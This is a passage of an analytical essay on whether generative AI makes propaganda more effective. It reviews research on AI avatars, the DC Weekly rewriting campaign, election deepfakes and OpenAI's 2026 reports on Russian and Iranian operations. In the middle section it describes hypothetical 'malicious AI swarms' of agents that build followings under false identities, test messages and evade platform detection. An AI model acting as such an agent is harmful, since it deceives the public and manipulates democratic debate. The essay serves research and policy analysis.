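Vesteinsson's main policy lesson in the 2023 interview was that relatively innocuous products could have "really pernicious effects", and that regulators needed to learn from that. He borrowed the term "dual-use" from debates about spyware, where it describes technology that has acceptable uses but that police or armed forces can also abuse. He put Team Jorge "on the far end of the spectrum", as political fixers doing dangerous work. Synthesia, by contrast, sells avatars that might liven up a company's compliance training, yet someone had used them to praise the Venezuelan economy.

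He did not propose a rule in the interview. Funk suggested that export controls and trade blacklists could help against firms that sell the means of repression, especially in the spyware market. Those measures could work against a company like Team Jorge, but they make little sense for a seller of training videos. In its follow-up article, Freedom House called for companies to be more transparent about their systems and for governments to pair this self-regulation with "meaningful government oversight".

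Dissidents use the same products. Isabel Linzer, who edited the 2025 case studies, wrote in the introduction that journalists had used AI avatars to present independent news about Venezuela's contested election, hiding their own identities to avoid arrest. Imran Khan's party used an avatar of him to deliver speeches he had written in prison, according to the 2024 edition of Freedom on the Net. A regulator who barred every avatar company from making news-style videos might stop the next House of News, but would also stop the Venezuelan journalists' broadcasts.

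By 2026 Vesteinsson could assess laws that governments had passed. He approved of narrow rules against specific harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and he called labelling AI content "a positive step". But India had combined its labelling requirement with an order that platforms remove any content the authorities flag within three hours, down from 36. In Mexico, the state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation intentionally, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026 the authorities there used the law to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. If the video was genuine, he benefited from the liar's dividend, since real evidence was dismissed as fake and the journalists who reported on it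 were arrested.

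## Whether cheaper production makes propaganda more effective

By 2024 Vesteinsson and his co-authors could show that propaganda networks were using generative AI, but they saw little sign that it had made the networks more influential. The operators may still have been learning to use it, or propagandists may never have been short of content, in which case producing it more cheaply would not help them much.

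### Attention as the limit

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour the second explanation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that fit what they already believe and are less critical of them. A crude fake is good enough for such readers, and some will pass it on knowing that it is false. Readers who dislike the message are very hard to win over, however realistic the fake. More fakes therefore compete for the same partisan audience. Generative AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but not to distribute.

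In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) support the same conclusion with research on political advertising. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. But a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another study, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. A covert operator with fake accounts and a small budget should expect to do worse than these campaigns.

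Simon and Altay, though, limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan think theirs fits best where rival parties can reach voters about equally well. A government that controls the main broadcasters and arrests its critics has no rival with equal reach, so American advertising experiments are a poor guide to Venezuela.

A simple formula makes the dispute more precise:

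effect = items made × views per item × change in belief per view

The table illustrates it with invented figures. The campaign starts with 100 items that get 1,000 views each, and one view in a thousand changes somebody's mind.

| Scenario | Items | Views per item | Minds changed per 1,000 views | Total minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Ten times the output, same views per item | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
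| Ten times the output, fixed total attention | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Fixed total attention, each view twice as persuasive | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |

Ten times the output changes ten times as many minds if every new item attracts its own viewers. But if total views are capped at 100,000, the items split those views and the campaign still changes 100 minds. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies something close to the second case.

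Views are very uneven, so neither extreme is realistic for a single campaign. In 2025, OpenAI reported on an operation whose TikTok channel had an AI newsreader. The channel posted 56 videos, which had between 87 and 63,300 views each. Someone who makes ten times as many videos gets ten times as many chances of a hit, and may take viewers from other channels. Propagandists can't all gain this way at once, because they would be taking viewers from each other.

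The formula also leaves out campaigns that aim to distract people or to frighten critics into silence.

### What AI might add besides volume

People who expect AI to make propaganda more effective think it will get each item more views or make each view more persuasive. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang.

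They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied language, adapt to reactions in real time, can work across platforms and need little human supervision. An operator could first use software to map a social network and choose communities worth entering. Agents would join each community, write in its slang and build a following. They could then test many versions of a message and quickly spread the one that got the best response.

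Swarms might get more views because their posts are likely to stay up longer if each account has its own wording and habits. Platforms catch coordinated accounts partly by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, so accounts that post identical text are easy to find. Each view might also be more persuasive, since people judge a claim partly by how many of their peers seem to accept it, and a swarm could show them dozens of apparently unconnected strangers who agree.

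Russia's Internet Research Agency tried something similar with human labour in 2016. Its team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at the peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. On Twitter, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as an example of how slow and expensive human operators are. But the agency was already publishing plenty, and its problem on Twitter was that its posts reached so few people. A swarm would do better only if its agents could win followers in communities that the agency's staff had failed to reach.

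Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applied the idea to Mali and Ethiopia. It defines swarms, analyzes how gaps in African-language training data affect attackers and defenders, describes operations that mix humans with AI, and makes proposals for governance, but it does not measure what swarms have done.

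*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested smaller parts of the idea by varying chatbots' prompts, extra training and use of personal information. It also examined whether chatbots that made more claims in a conversation shifted participants' attitudes further. Such experiments measure persuasion under favourable conditions, because the participants have agreed to talk, whereas a covert operator must first get a stranger to reply. Simon and Altay also point to emerging evidence that AI-driven microtargeting has had limited success in political campaigns.

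The evidence is somewhat better for a more modest technique. Propagandists have long posted the same message from many accounts, because people tend to find a claim truer when they see it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* concerns a version of this method in which an AI model rewords the message for each post. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) cites experimental research in which people were significantly more likely to take reworded posts than copied ones as a sign of real social consensus. This supports the case that AI gives propagandists new powers, although people can believe a consensus exists without coming to share it.

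### A Russian site before and after AI

In another paper called *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign that switched to AI partway through. DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with instructions on what slant to give them. The researchers could date the change because the wording of the articles suddenly became original, and because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, one of which named the model as GPT-3.

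The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its earlier level. To be conservative, they used the site's busier months as the baseline, since output had fallen in the two months before the switch. They could not rule out that other changes inside the operation happened at the same time.

Cheaper writing does not obviously explain the increase, because copying an article costs almost nothing. AI may instead have saved time choosing stories, since the leaked notes include a model's scores for each story's importance. A clearer benefit was that searching for a sentence from the site no longer led to the original article.

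To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a topic model, which estimates what share of an article belongs to each of 28 topics. They calculated each article's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of one topic. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and highest for one spread evenly over all 28. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers interpreted as broader coverage. But this average measures how mixed the individual articles were, so a site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would still score zero.

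The new sources are more direct evidence of a wider range, and the site's emphasis also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained when the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

For the persuasion test, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They analysed responses from 880 American adults, who read an article and then rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from (p = 0.513).

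In terms of the formula, the number of items rose while the change in belief per view stayed about the same. This fits Vesteinsson's argument about scale but does not suggest that AI made the writing more persuasive. The researchers did not measure views per item, so their results cannot settle the dispute over attention. The model was also far weaker than those of 2026, so a new test could produce different results.

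The number of people who read the rewritten articles may not matter much. Wack and colleagues think the articles mainly served to make DC Weekly look like a working news outlet. Alongside them, the operation spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Cheap filler can help a few lies succeed even if nobody reads it, a benefit the formula leaves out.

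### Fakes that did not need AI

Kapoor and Narayanan tested their argument on WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These included parodies, chatbots' mistaken answers and speeches that candidates had openly translated with AI. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces.

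Half the cases were deceptive. For each of these, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes, made without AI, were seven times as common as AI content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

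This is good evidence that the well-known fakes of 2024 did not depend on AI. It is weaker evidence about propaganda produced in volume. A few hundred dollars is a small price for one imitation of President Biden's voice, but 1,000 videos at $300 each would cost $300,000. A Synthesia subscription of the kind behind House of News cost about $30 a month. Like Freedom House's tally, the database contains only cases that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not measure voters' beliefs, but inferred a small effect from the lack of evidence for a large one.

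Daepp and colleagues looked for uses that such lists tend to miss. In 64 hours of interviews, they spoke to 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its election ended that June. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, such as influencers and campaign consultants.

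They too heard of relatively few deceptive deepfakes. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly because they feared being sued or losing the reputation that brought them work. One consultant made a candidate's picture "more cartoony", reasoning that people who liked the message would not care whether the image was real.

Creators benefited more from AI's efficiency than from its realism, since older editing methods could often produce realistic content. They could work in languages they did not speak and turn text into video. They could also vary the wording of posts so that fact-checkers and spam filters would not detect a paid campaign. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT gave a hashtag campaign more variety than a hired writer could. Operators still paid people to post, since labour in India was cheap.

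Daepp and colleagues agree with the sceptics that political deepfakes were rarer than expected, but disagree about why. They think legal and social risks held creators back more than cost or distribution did. When the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs introduced a fee of $1 a month, Indian fact-checkers saw fewer clones made with its software. The price was trivial, but paying it tied users to an identifiable account. Legal and social risks do little to restrain foreign governments or anonymous troll groups, and a campaign with money can buy distribution from influencers and content farms.

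The interviews support the view that AI does more than save money, because posts that escape detection can gather more views. They did not test the effect on audiences, as nearly all the interviewees were experts or professionals. The researchers also did not speak to any propagandists in Taiwan, so what they learned about foreign operations there came from people trying to stop those operations.

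### State campaigns in 2026

Most of the state-linked campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 found only small audiences. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably came from China, one of which produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI scored the campaigns 1 and 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, and CyberScoop reported little evidence of attention outside their own networks. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Individual posts received few views, according to Fortune (2026), although the campaign's Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

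AI had not removed the need for staff either. In February, OpenAI described a Chinese effort to silence critics that involved at least hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems. StopFake reported that Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, used synthetic news anchors and deepfake endorsements in the April election. Fidesz lost heavily, and the opposition Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats. One election cannot show what AI contributed, since Fidesz might have done even worse without it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such material reliably wins votes.

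Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, did much better. OpenAI scored a Russian operation in Latin America 5 and an Iranian article-writing campaign 4. These were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operation released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which means the claim had spread far enough to worry the authorities but does not show how many people believed it.

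AI played a modest part in the Russian campaign. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

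The operators' widest-reaching success relied on a fake email address, and forging an email does not require a language model. By their own account, they impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Peruvian and Polish outlets covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators' reports are unreliable, however, because OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

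The Iranian campaign is better evidence here because the same operators used ChatGPT for two kinds of work. They polished long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and pitched them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI gave the commenting a score of only 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles spread much further than the comments because real outlets supplied an audience. OpenAI saw this pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years.

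This supports the sceptics' claim that distribution matters more than output, but the AI also helped the Iranians get that distribution. Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that it was valuable to them "above and beyond just being a shortcut", since it gave them English that editors found authentic. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. In 2024 OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo had said that AI did not help operators overcome the problem of distribution, according to an NPR report that LAist republished, and the Iranian articles are a partial exception to that. Their effect on readers is less clear, because according to CyberScoop they often attracted few comments or social media reactions.
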